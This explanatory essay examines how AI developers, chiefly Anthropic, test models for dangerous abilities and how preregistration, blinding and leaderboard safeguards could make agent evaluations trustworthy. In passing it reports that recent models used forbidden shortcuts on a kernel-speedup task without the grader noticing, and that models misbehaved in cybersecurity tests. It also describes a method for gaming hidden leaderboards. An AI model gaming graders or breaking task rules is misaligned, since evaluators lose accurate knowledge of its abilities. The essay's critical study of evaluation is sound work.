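In November 2025, the threshold was the ability to do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. No short test can measure that directly, so Anthropic used sets of smaller tasks. In one set, a score below 0.6 would rule the ability out, and anything higher would require closer scrutiny. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. It also passed the limit on most tasks in another set, but solved only 21 of 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, where it needed to solve more than half to pass the limit.

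The SWE-bench result is less reassuring than it looks, because even a very good model might stay below the limit if the tests are too demanding. Annotators expected the 45 problems to take over an hour each, and a later check of the whole benchmark flagged 58% of the problems in that group for overly demanding tests.

To assess dangerous abilities, Anthropic tested several versions of the model saved during training and used the highest score from any of them. This precaution made it harder to reach the convenient conclusion that the model lacked those abilities, although the same method would make a model look better on a leaderboard.

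### A survey replaces the tests

For the closer scrutiny, Anthropic asked 18 of its technical staff to spend over two hours trying Opus 4.5 on their own research tasks. Most were among the 30 heaviest users of its coding agent, Claude Code. The survey could help rule out the ability only if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold.

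None of the 18 thought it could. The median estimate was a 100% gain in productivity, or 2 times, and the mean was 220%, or 3.2 times, so the survey would have failed if the limit had applied to the mean. A median is a sensible measure here because one very high answer can raise the mean a lot. But Anthropic doesn't say in its account of the survey whether it chose the median before the answers came in.

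By the time of Opus 4.6, most of the automated tests were saturated: models scored too high to be distinguished from one another. Anthropic stopped treating the tests as useful evidence and relied mainly on another survey. Dropping a saturated test is normal when the test tracks progress, but when it is meant to rule out a danger, a high score is a warning. Anthropic defends its decision by arguing that the tests cover short tasks, while a junior researcher has to manage vague projects for weeks. This is a fair point about the tests' limits, but it leaves the company with less evidence that the model is safe than it had before.

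In the new survey, Anthropic asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. This made the survey stricter, because it is easier to answer yes to this question than to the November one. Anthropic also recruited staff from a wider range of jobs instead of concentrating on heavy users, whose work might be unusually easy to automate. This made the survey more representative but probably also more reassuring, and the mean productivity gain fell from 220% to 152%. Anthropic dropped the November limits without replacing them with anything specific.

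Of the 16 participants, 11 thought a replacement was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the other five. All five either had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. Elsewhere in the card, the result appears as 0 of 16.

Anthropic had a reason to ask again, since several of the five who said yes had given other answers inconsistent with that, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. But the company didn't follow up with the 11 who said no, some of whom might also have misread the question. Developers make the same mistake when they look for errors only in failed tests. A follow-up from colleagues who are preparing a release may also nudge people towards the convenient answer.

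The original answers would still have met November's limit on opinions, because five in 16 is 31%, well under half. Anthropic would have had a stronger case if it had kept the old limit and reported the five.

The choice of scaffold also greatly affected the result of one test, in which the model had to speed up a kernel. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speed-up represents about eight hours of expert work and a 300-fold speed-up about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. From the standard result alone, readers would have concluded that the model fell short of both levels. Anthropic published both results and admitted that its case for ruling the ability out was "more tenuous than for any previous model".

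Some of the changes that favored Anthropic's conclusion were sound. Its earlier cards had included two other versions of the kernel task that forbade certain shortcuts. Recent models used the shortcuts anyway and the grader didn't detect it, so Anthropic dropped both versions from the Opus 4.5 card. This removed some high scores, but those scores came partly from breaking the rules, and anyone who reads the transcripts can see the fault.

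A change to one of the biological tests is harder to judge. Experts used the model to plan a difficult virology procedure, and Anthropic had registered in advance that an average below 4.5 critical errors out of a possible 18 would be an important warning. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic lowered that threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts. Participants averaged 6.6 errors, which was above both thresholds. But if a later model's users averaged three errors, that would trigger the warning only under the old threshold. Anthropic printed both figures, so readers will be able to check later results against each.

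### A different threshold

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy, which replaced the threshold about entry-level researchers. The card for Claude Mythos Preview was the first to apply the new version. According to Anthropic, the closest replacement for the old threshold covers models with enough independence and access to sensitive systems to do serious sabotage. Mythos Preview and several earlier models fall under this threshold. A separate threshold covers AI that compresses two years of research progress into one, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached it.

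In November, February and April, the conclusion was that the model had not crossed the research threshold. Someone who read only the conclusions could easily miss that April's was based on a different threshold. The new threshold resembles the level that the previous policy placed above the old one and described as dramatic acceleration.

The change matters because Anthropic reports a fourfold gain in productivity in the same card. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what the company meant by that figure. On one straightforward reading, the gain equals what Anthropic would get if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour. November's survey could help rule out the old threshold only if its median was below threefold. If the fourfold figure is comparable to that median, Mythos Preview would have failed the old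 check.

The fourfold estimate may be far too high, because people can overestimate such gains, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. But if Anthropic discounts it for that reason, it should also discount the lower estimates it found reassuring in November and February.

The card also relies on trends. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by more than the trend predicted. It attributes the excess to factors other than AI speeding up research, but holds this conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model. To assess that conclusion, an outsider would need to know what the other factors were and how much each contributed.

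The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was back on the trend. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's calculation, which fits a line through eight earlier models' scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. The line rises about 13.6 points a year, and Opus 4.7 is one point above it, or about four weeks ahead. The commenter takes this as a sign that Mythos Preview had not sped up Anthropic's research.

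That may be right, but the trend is a weak test if a model on the line counts as evidence against acceleration while a model above it is attributed to something else. Anthropic could strengthen the test by stating before the next release how far above the line a model would have to be to count as evidence of acceleration, and what would show that AI-assisted research was the cause.

### Comparisons with earlier models

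Later system cards rely on findings about earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model doesn't advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes the model's research ability as comparable to that of Claude Mythos 5 and not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. Comparing a new model with one the company has already studied at length is reasonable, but if Anthropic was wrong about the earlier model, it will be wrong about the new one for the same reason.

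The comparison with "research scientists and engineers" is also looser than November's comparison with an entry-level researcher who works remotely, because a model could replace that researcher long before it could replace the whole staff.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, draws on a wider range of evidence. It includes measures of how much the model speeds up Anthropic's research, where it falls on the capability trend, its weaknesses compared with human researchers, and tests by METR. Anthropic reports that METR's findings are consistent with its own. An outside check is better support than a survey of colleagues, though how much better depends on what METR could test.

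Anthropic also finds that the model's effect on research is "in line with current trends". The policy sets a fixed threshold, so if the trend is upward, some model will eventually cross it without a sudden jump. Being on trend is therefore reassuring about sudden jumps, but readers also need to know how far the model is from the threshold.

The September card contains a change in the other direction, one that was inconvenient for Anthropic. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model from very low to low because its models had recently misbehaved in cybersecurity tests.

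Mowshowitz thought the company was right to release Opus 4.6, but wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the company's process was "breaking down" and wasn't on track to reliably reach the right answer for Opus 5. A poor method can produce a correct finding on one model, especially while models are well short of the threshold, but the quality of the method will matter more as they get closer.

### Results without an argument

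Anthropic at least explained why it thought high scores were compatible with safety. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argues that companies usually don't. He found that in their reports on dangerous abilities, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic listed results that often seemed strong, then concluded that the model was safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

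His clearest example is OpenAI's o3. The companion post *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* describes four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI considered the first close to saturation, and o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but could not yet do so. It did not explain how it reached that conclusion from the scores, or what scores would have led to the opposite one.

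OpenAI may have been right about o3. Knowing the answers to written questions is very different from making something in a laboratory, and a company could argue that its tests leave out the hardest steps. But it has to make that argument in the report, preferably with a test of those steps. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether any score would have changed the conclusion.

Stein-Perlman also thinks that companies underestimate their models by not trying hard enough to get good results from them, and that they publish too little for outsiders to tell how serious this is. The companion post suggests that Anthropic may have done this in its tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company said could not do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The gap between 190 and 427 times for Opus 4.6 shows how much a better scaffold can improve results. A company that wants to show that a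 model can't do something can easily get that result by testing it half-heartedly, perhaps without intending to.

### A checklist for reports

Two months after Stein-Perlman's post, McCaslin and colleagues proposed a reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). It has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of reporting the researchers consider exemplary. Developers can use it as a checklist when writing a report, and outsiders can use it to grade one. So far it covers only tests of chemical and biological abilities, and the researchers expect to revise it as testing methods improve.

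The standard is meant to let third parties judge how rigorous a test was, but many reports don't include enough information for that. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) applied the criteria to three reports from spring 2025. All three predate the standard, so any gaps in them don't show that developers ignored it. The researchers also note that several companies already share many details with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes. Some readers of a thin public report may therefore have been well informed, but the public has no way to know what they thought of it.

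A developer can tick most of the boxes on a checklist by thoroughly describing a bad test. If the refund shop reported its tasks, its number of trials and the exact rules of the grader that reads only closing messages, the report would be complete but the 91% would still be wrong. A competent reader would quickly spot the problem from that report, but could not from the 91% alone.

### Do fuller reports only contain better excuses?

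Anthropic's cards seem to support the more cynical view that a company that explains itself at length has more room to make a convenient conclusion sound careful. The cards are long and unusually candid, yet the company cleared every model while its grounds for doing so kept changing. For example, in the account of the second survey, each step has a plausible reason, but together the steps reduce five yes answers to zero.

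However, critics know about the five because Anthropic published the original answers. Readers can also use those answers to redo the assessment, which they couldn't do with an excuse that came without figures. Five in 16 would still have passed under November's limit on opinions, which supports the company, but the fourfold figure for Mythos Preview would probably have failed under November's limit on productivity.

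The cynical view is more convincing about explanations than about commitments. An explanation written after the result can fit almost any result, and a longer one isn't necessarily better evidence. A commitment, however, can become inconvenient for the developer that made it. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's abilities, to avoid difficult judgements near the threshold. Less than three months later, it kept that promise by writing one for Opus 4.6.

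A developer can still change a limit after publishing it, as the new policy of February 2026 shows, but anyone who has kept the old card can see the change and ask about it. This only helps if somebody reads both cards, and few people will compare hundreds of pages. Even when summarising a short article on benchmark settings, a news site left out the most important caveat.

Developers could make the comparison much easier by opening each report with a short table. For each important conclusion, the table would give the previous report's grounds, the current grounds, the reason for any difference, and a result that would have led to the opposite conclusion. The refund shop would need only one row: "In March we counted tasks passed on all four trials. In June we still do. Below 80%, we would have kept staff on every refund."

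## Fixing the test and the threshold in advance

After its agent has passed, the shop can easily say that it would have kept staff on every refund if the score had been below 80%. If it had published that commitment before the June test and the agent had scored 76%, the shop would have had to either keep the staff or explain publicly why it was breaking that commitment.

Preregistration makes such promises checkable. In science it usually works like this:

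1. Researchers write down their question, what they will measure, which cases they will leave out and how they will analyse the results.
2. They file the plan with a registry, such as AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework, which records the date.
3. They collect the data.
4. They report every result the plan called for, and label any later change or extra analysis.

A preregistered study can still go unpublished if the result is dull, because journals prefer positive findings. Registered reports deal with that problem. *Practical routes to preregistration* describes the format, which the journal *Cortex* launched in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer. Researchers submit their plan before they collect any data, and reviewers judge whether the study could answer a worthwhile question. If so, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers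 follow the plan. After that, they can make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval, though they may add exploratory analyses at the end.

The idea predates its use at *Cortex*. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) traces it to the parapsychologist Martin Johnson, who introduced a prototype in the *European Journal of Parapsychology* in the mid-1970s.

### A plan for the refund agent

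Suppose the shop wants to claim that its agent handles at least 80% of refund requests correctly on all four of four trials. It could file this plan on 31 May:

| Item | What the shop commits to |
|---|---|
| Agent | The version of 31 May, with its model, instructions and tools listed, and no changes until the test is over |
| Tasks | 200 requests drawn at random from those that customers send in June; two members of staff write down the correct result for each before the agent sees it |
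| Trials | Four per task, each starting from a clean copy of the database |
| Grader | A program that compares the database with the correct result, and also fails any trial in which the agent reports a refund that the database doesn't show |
| Exclusions | Repeat every trial that overlaps with an outage in the payment server's log, whether the agent passed or failed |
| Threshold | At least 170 of the 200 tasks correct on all four trials |
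| If it passes | "In a test we planned in May, our agent got at least 170 of 200 refund requests right four times out of four." |
| If it fails | "Our agent missed the standard we set in May. Staff will go on approving every refund." |

The shop publishes the exact score either way, on the same page and by the same date.

The threshold is 170 rather than 160 (80% of 200) to make it less likely that an agent passes by luck. An agent that handles exactly 80% of requests would get 160 or more right about half the time, but would reach 170 only about 4% of the time. An agent that handles 90% would reach 170 about 99% of the time. One that handles 85% is good enough for the claim but would pass only slightly more than half the time. If the shop thinks its agent is about that good, it should plan a longer test from the start.

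At ShellBench's $1.10 an attempt, the 800 trials would cost $880. The staff's time would probably cost more.

A plan also has to account for repeated tests. If the shop tests five versions of the agent in five months, and each has an 80% chance of handling any given request, the chance that at least one version reaches 170 is about 20%. Even with a good plan for every test, the shop could publish only the one that went well, so it should number its tests and publish the earlier results next to the latest one.

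### Trying the agent in secret

A medical researcher who files a plan before recruiting patients can't know how they will respond, but the shop can test its agent before filing because the agent is already on its computers. The shop could run 800 trials on old requests over a weekend, see the agent get 172 tasks right, and file a plan on Monday to test those same requests with a threshold of 170. The registry would record Monday's date correctly, and nobody could tell that the shop had chosen the threshold after seeing the results.

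That's why the plan above uses June's requests, which don't exist on 31 May. The shop may still choose a threshold it expects its agent to reach, but the agent will have to reach it on June's requests.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, solve a related problem by waiting for a model that doesn't exist yet. They are concerned with research in which a language model labels the data. In their example, a researcher wants to show that an intervention makes people eat less, and has a model read participants' food diaries and judge whether they ate less afterwards. If the first set of instructions shows no effect, the researcher can reword them, change the output format or turn up the randomness until an effect appears, and then report only that version. Adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result is called p-hacking.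 Someone who reruns the published version on the same model may well get the same answer, so the result can look reproducible.

Under their protocol, the researcher uses current models to settle the whole procedure, then registers it together with a rule for which future models will count. The rule has to be precise enough for a stranger to decide whether any new release qualifies. It might name the model families and set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, and it should cover what happens if a model gives too many unusable answers. The researcher then waits and runs the registered analysis on the first eligible model to come out.

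To test the protocol, Thomas and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers. In one, a model labels 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the correct share of AI reviews is presumably zero. In the other, a model reads 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picks the day on which the person ate fewer calories. Nobody had intervened between the two days, so the later day should have fewer calories about half the time. The researchers counted a result as a false effect if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or picked the later day in at least 53% of the pairs.

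They used 11 configurations, meaning combinations of instructions and settings. Some were neutral, but one nudged the model by describing the later day as a follow-up on which people might have switched to healthier food. They tried all 11 on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, 14 of which came out before they registered their own plan on 25 March 2026 and six afterwards.

| | Configurations with a false effect | No false effect on the next model |
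|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews, all models | 23 | 17 (73.9%) |
| Food diaries, all models | 44 | 32 (72.7%) |
| Registered check, both tasks | 7 | 6 (85.7%) |

The registered check compared GPT 5.4, the last model before the plan, with Grok 4.20, the first eligible model after it. With only seven cases, an observed rate of 85.7% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 49% to 97%.

The researchers also considered a cleverer cheat, who registers the configuration that has produced the largest false effect or the one that has worked most often so far. Even then, at least 60% of the false effects failed to carry over to the next model. When the researchers built a real effect into the diary data, a test on the next model detected it about as often as a repeat test on the same model. The median wait from a random date to the next eligible release was only about ten days.

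But many of the false effects in the diary test may have been luck rather than tricks that stopped working on a new model. A model that answered by tossing a coin would pick the later day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. Its false effect would then fail to carry over to another coin-tossing model about 69% of the time, close to the 72.7% that Thomas and colleagues found. They chose the 53% threshold to pick up small shifts, and note that the usual 5% significance level would require 59%, which only two of their diary results reach. The diary result still supports committing early, because a fresh test exposes lucky results, but it is weaker evidence about whether manipulated instructions transfer from one model to the next.

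None of this shows that preregistration makes claims about agents more accurate. Thomas and colleagues measured labels on two yes-or-no questions and tested neither agents nor reliability. Their protocol also suits a researcher who treats the model as a replaceable instrument, but the shop's product is the agent itself. Mara can't learn from a test of the next model how the current one will handle her refund.

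It protects even less against the companies that build models, because they have the next model before anybody else. Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview weeks before its system card came out. If Anthropic registered a plan to test "the next Claude", its staff might already have tried that model.

The protocol would be more useful for checking graders. An evaluator who uses a language model to judge transcripts can register the judge's instructions, wait for a new model from another company and see whether the scores hold.

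### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Medicine has used public registries for much longer. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were listed in a public registry before publication.

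The trials' other results suggest that registration mattered. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main outcome. If they had been free to choose their main outcome at the end, they could have reported success in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials, or 48 to 56%, about the same as before 2000.

But Kaplan and Irvin say that their study can't show cause. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add a benefit, and the institute had become more closely involved in running its trials. The dates are also a problem, because the registry comes from a 1997 law and 12 of the 25 "preregistered" trials had started before then, some as early as 1991. Those researchers can't have registered their plans there before they began, although they may have fixed their main outcomes in some other document.

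Psychology shows a similar pattern. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. *Preregistration in practice* summarises two further comparisons, by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues, which cover preregistered studies more broadly and find smaller gaps.

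| Share of positive results | Not registered | Registered |
|---|---|---|
| Heart trials (Kaplan and Irvin) | 57% | 8% |
| Psychology (Scheel and colleagues) | 96% | 44% |
| Psychology (Schäfer and Schwarz) | 79% | 64% |
| Psychology (Toth and colleagues) | 66% | 48% |

Fewer positive results are an improvement only if the missing ones were false. The table can't show whether they were, because the researchers it compares either chose whether to register or worked in different decades. Psychologists may prefer a registered report when they doubt a hypothesis, since the journal will publish the result even if the hypothesis fails. That would lower the share of positive results even if registration changed nobody's behaviour.

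*Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs favoured the new drug as often as unregistered ones, even after allowing for sample size and industry sponsorship. One explanation the researchers offer is that sponsors registered the trials they expected to go well.

A randomised experiment could separate these explanations. For agents, sixty teams might receive the same refund agent and the same tasks, and half of them, chosen at random, would have to file their measure and exclusions before running the agent. The organisers would then run the agent on several thousand fresh tasks and compare each team's published score with the result on the same measure. If the teams that didn't have to file exaggerated more, the rule would be the likely reason, because random assignment would have spread careful and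 careless teams roughly evenly between the groups. None of the studies above used this design. Thomas and colleagues came closest in one respect, since they used tasks with known right answers and could tell a false effect from a real one.

### When researchers don't follow their plans

Registration does little if researchers can depart from the plan without anyone noticing. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. It compared each trial's published outcomes with those in its pre-trial protocol or registry entry. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require researchers to report their planned outcomes and declare any changes.

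In 58 of the 67 trials, the comparison turned up departures that nobody had declared. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. On average, each paper also included 5.4 new outcomes without saying that they were new. The team didn't object to changes as such, and counted any change that the paper declared as correct reporting. (It added two outcomes to its own study at the end and said so.)

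Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, and the *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. Checking a single trial took the team between one and seven hours, so few readers will do it themselves.

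In 2023, Protzko and colleagues published a paper about good research practice, based on a study of 16 newly discovered effects in social psychology. According to *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), they reported that 86% of their replications succeeded and credited this to large samples, preregistration and openness. Bak-Coleman and Devezer, in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, objected that the project had set out to study something else, and that the researchers hadn't preregistered the analyses of replicability, although the paper said they had. Jessica (2023), in *of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, adds that the paper's measure of replicability departed from earlier definitions in three ways, which makes its claim of "high" replicability hard to interpret.

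After investigating for more than seven months, *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper. Jessica (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, quotes the retraction notice, which lists "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data" among the faults. Protzko's co-authors included the executive director of the Center for Open Science, a leading advocate of preregistration. Hill (2024), in *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*, quotes the team: "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors".

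Jessica, a computer scientist, reviewed the paper for the journal during the investigation. She looked for the preregistrations of the pilot studies, which the paper also mentioned, and found only a handful. She now thinks people should preregister if they find it useful, but shouldn't expect it to make their results solid science.

Even if the researchers had followed a plan exactly, their study couldn't have supported its main conclusion, because it included no comparison that could show whether their methods caused the results. The public files still helped, because they let critics check whether the plans existed.

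### Objections from machine learning

Agent developers have their own reason to be wary of preregistration, because much of their work is exploration. They try a prompt, read some transcripts and try another. Bell and Kampman acknowledge that even psychologists disagree about whether preregistration suits computational work. They suggest that a team could register how it will search, such as the range of settings and the rule for choosing the best one, without predicting which that will be. Or it could explore freely first and register only the final test.

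The refund shop can do the latter with little difficulty. It can change the agent every day until 31 May and only has to leave it alone while the test runs. It can also publish anything interesting it finds in June's transcripts, as long as it says it wasn't looking for it.

*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They found the registered reports more rigorous and no less novel or creative, which is some evidence against the worry that planning makes research timid. The sample is small, and the papers come from psychology and neuroscience, where a plan doesn't go out of date within weeks. A registered report on an AI model may be less useful if customers have switched to another model by the time reviewers approve the plan.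 For most product claims, a dated plan on a public registry is more practical.

A more serious complaint is that plans are often vague, late or ignored. *Registration quality and availability of publications for clinical trials in Germany* found that researchers had registered only 59% of the trials in its database in advance. A plan to "evaluate refund accuracy on representative tasks" would allow every figure from 54% to 94% in the shop's first test. A team can check for vagueness by giving the plan and the transcripts to two outsiders. If they calculate different scores, the plan is still too vague.

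Researchers can also fill in the preregistration form as a formality. In Toth and colleagues' comparison, 72% of preregistered studies included a reason for their sample size, compared with 29% of those that weren't preregistered, but including a reason wasn't associated with having a larger sample.

A team could also file ten plans privately and reveal only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues answer that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-identical plans and that the Open Science Framework makes plans public after a set period. Those rules help only if readers check whether the team filed other plans.

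Thomas and colleagues think the multiverse analysis that Bell and Kampman recommend is an inadequate safeguard, because whoever runs it also chooses which variations to include. The analysis works best with a plan that lists the variations in advance. A team that registers this list can't drop awkward variations unnoticed, and readers see more than a single score.

### Safety thresholds as advance commitments

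A developer that ties safeguards to dangerous abilities, as Anthropic does in its Responsible Scaling Policy, also commits itself in advance. Like the shop's plan, this commitment needs a test, a threshold and a consequence.

However, an inconclusive result should have opposite effects on a reliability claim and a safety commitment. The shop can't claim that its agent is reliable if its test is too short to show it, but a developer whose safety test is too short to detect a dangerous ability may wrongly conclude that the model lacks it. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt out of 20 on average would fail all of 20 independent attempts about 36% of the time. A safety commitment should therefore say in advance what happens if the result is unclear. The cautious choice is to treat the threshold as crossed until better evidence rules that out.

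In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and changed both the threshold and the consequence. It replaced the threshold about entry-level researchers with the two thresholds that it then applied to Mythos Preview. The old consequence was a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

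The condition about competitors points to the argument for the change. If one careful company stops while the others carry on, another company will develop the dangerous ability anyway, perhaps with fewer precautions, and the careful company will lose its influence over how the industry behaves. On this view, a promise to pause makes sense only if rivals make it too.

However, Anthropic had competitors when it made the original promise, so competition can't have come as a surprise. The company also judges for itself whether its lead is significant. In a close race it may never have such a lead, and the pledge would then never apply when the pressure to cut corners is greatest, which gives the public little to rely on.

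The timing makes the change harder to judge. The new policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview. A rewrite that large must have taken much longer than a day, and nothing shows that Anthropic wrote it to suit the model. But the company had the model when the old rules lapsed, and an outsider can't tell how much the people who wrote the new policy knew about the model's abilities.

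Anthropic met the standard that Goldacre and colleagues applied to medical trials, because it changed its rules openly. But that standard only covers honest reporting, and they deliberately didn't judge whether researchers had good reasons for their changes. A company can therefore meet it while weakening a safeguard.

A developer can revise a threshold without raising this suspicion if it keeps the old one for every model already in training, or reports the next model's results against both thresholds. Likewise, if the refund shop decides in mid-June that 170 is too strict, it can file a plan with a lower threshold for July's requests and still report June's score against 170.

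## Separating those who measure from those who make the claim

A plan filed in May limits what the refund shop can change in June, but the people who run the test may still be the ones who built the agent and will write the advert. The shop can also hide the score from its analysts until they have settled the method, keep the test tasks away from its developers, or have the test run by someone who gains nothing if the agent passes.

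### Hiding the result until the method is final

Decades ago, Richard Feynman and other physicists noticed that new estimates of physical constants were often closer to the published values than their margins of error would suggest (MacCoun and Perlmutter, 2015, *Blind analysis*). Physicists probably went back to check their equipment when a value looked odd, but stopped checking when it was close to the published one.

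Blind analysis hides the results that researchers might otherwise use to decide when to stop checking their work. A computer program alters the data, for example by adding a secret number to every result. The researchers then use the altered figures to debug their software, decide which measurements to throw out and settle the method. Under the definition that Christensen quotes from the article, they must finish this work before anyone reveals the real result. MacCoun and Perlmutter told Inside Higher Ed that several branches of physics already work this way.

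Adding a secret number to the results would help the shop less than it helps a physicist. Suppose a program adds six points to the shop's 75%, so the team sees 81%. When the team leaves out the 20 broken trials, the figure rises to 89%. The team can't tell whether the agent has reached its 80% pass mark, but it can see that the exclusion raised the score. A company that simply wants a higher score can use that information, but a physicist who favours a particular value can't steer towards it without knowing the true result.

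Hiding which version of the agent produced which transcripts works better. Say the shop wants to know whether June's version beats March's. A colleague outside the team runs both, removes the dates and version numbers, and randomly labels one version's transcripts A and the other's B. The team reads them, fixes the grader and decides on exclusions. If dropping the gift-card tasks would widen A's lead, the team doesn't know whether A is the version it hopes to sell. The colleague reveals which version is which only after the rules are final.

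Blinding suits work on agents because people often discover their criteria by reading outputs. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* presents it as an alternative to preregistration in which one person disguises the data and another designs the analysis. The analyst can change the plan after seeing the disguised data, as long as the outcome stays hidden. The shop's staff could therefore tighten their standard for an apologetic email halfway through without knowing which version would score lower as a result.

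The labels can fail to hide the version if June's agent ends every message with "Happy to help!" and the staff recognise it. The shop can check by asking them to guess the version 100 times. Pure guessing would get 60 or more right only about 3% of the time, so a score that high suggests the staff can often tell which version they are seeing.

Blinding also doesn't fix a standard that is too lenient for both versions, and it can't stop the shop from withholding a comparison that June's version loses. When there is only one agent to test, the shop can at least give whoever decides on exclusions the payment server's log without saying which trials passed.

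### How a hidden test leaks

Developers can't tune an agent to tasks they have never seen, but every score they receive tells them a little about those tasks. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how quickly this adds up in competitions like those on Kaggle, a website where teams submit lists of answers to questions whose correct answers the organisers withhold. A cheat who knows nothing about the subject can do this:

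1. Submit many lists of random yes-or-no answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least half.
3. Answer each question the way most of the kept lists do.

Each kept list scores slightly above chance by luck, and the vote combines these small gains. By a rough calculation, with 4,000 questions and 500 random lists, the final list would get about 58% of those questions right and 50% of any others. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 answers used for the leaderboard and 8,000 held in reserve. Under Kaggle's usual method, the leaderboard score became more inflated with every batch of submissions, while the score on the reserve stayed close to 50%.

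Honest developers do a milder version of the same thing when they keep each change that raised the hidden score and drop each one that lowered it, because some of the changes they keep raised the score only by luck.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, releases less information. The organiser chooses a step, such as five percentage points, and treats each new version as follows:

1. Calculate its score on the hidden tasks.
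2. If that score beats the last released score by more than the step, release it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise, release the old score again.

| Version | Score on hidden tasks | Score the team receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 60% |
| 2 | 64% | 60% |
| 3 | 58% | 60% |
| 4 | 67% | 65% |
| 5 | 69% | 65% |
| 6 | 72% | 70% |

The team never learns that version 2 was a little better than version 1 or that version 3 was worse, so it can't build on those small differences. With a five-point step, the released score can rise only about 20 times, no matter how many versions the team submits.

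With k submissions and n hidden tasks, the worst-case error in the best released score grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3) under the Ladder, but can grow like √(k/n) under Kaggle's method. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 therefore multiplies the Ladder's limit by about 1.26, while the error under Kaggle's method can grow by a factor of 10.

A fixed step is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step from the data. Suppose the shop's new agent and its previous best get different results on 20 of 200 hidden tasks. The step is then about 2.2 points, and the new agent has to succeed on at least 13 of those 20 tasks before the team sees a higher score. An equally good agent would do this by luck about 13% of the time.

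They reran this version on 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest with 200 teams, and the rankings barely changed. That contest had little overfitting, so the rerun shows only that the Ladder does little harm to an honest competition. The evidence that it stops cheating comes from the simulated attack.

The Ladder's guarantee also depends on how many accounts each team holds. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of hidden data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company that can enter private variants under several names could collect separate scores under each one.

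The reusable holdout checks whether a result on the tuning tasks also holds on the hidden ones. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that sits between the developers and the hidden data. If the shop's agent gets 82% on the tuning tasks and 80% on the hidden ones, the program reports that the two scores are close without giving a number. If the agent gets 91% and 79%, the program reveals the hidden score with random noise added, perhaps as 77%. Each time the program reveals a score, it uses up part of a budget. As long as the developers seldom overfit, they can make a vast number of checks before the budget runs out.

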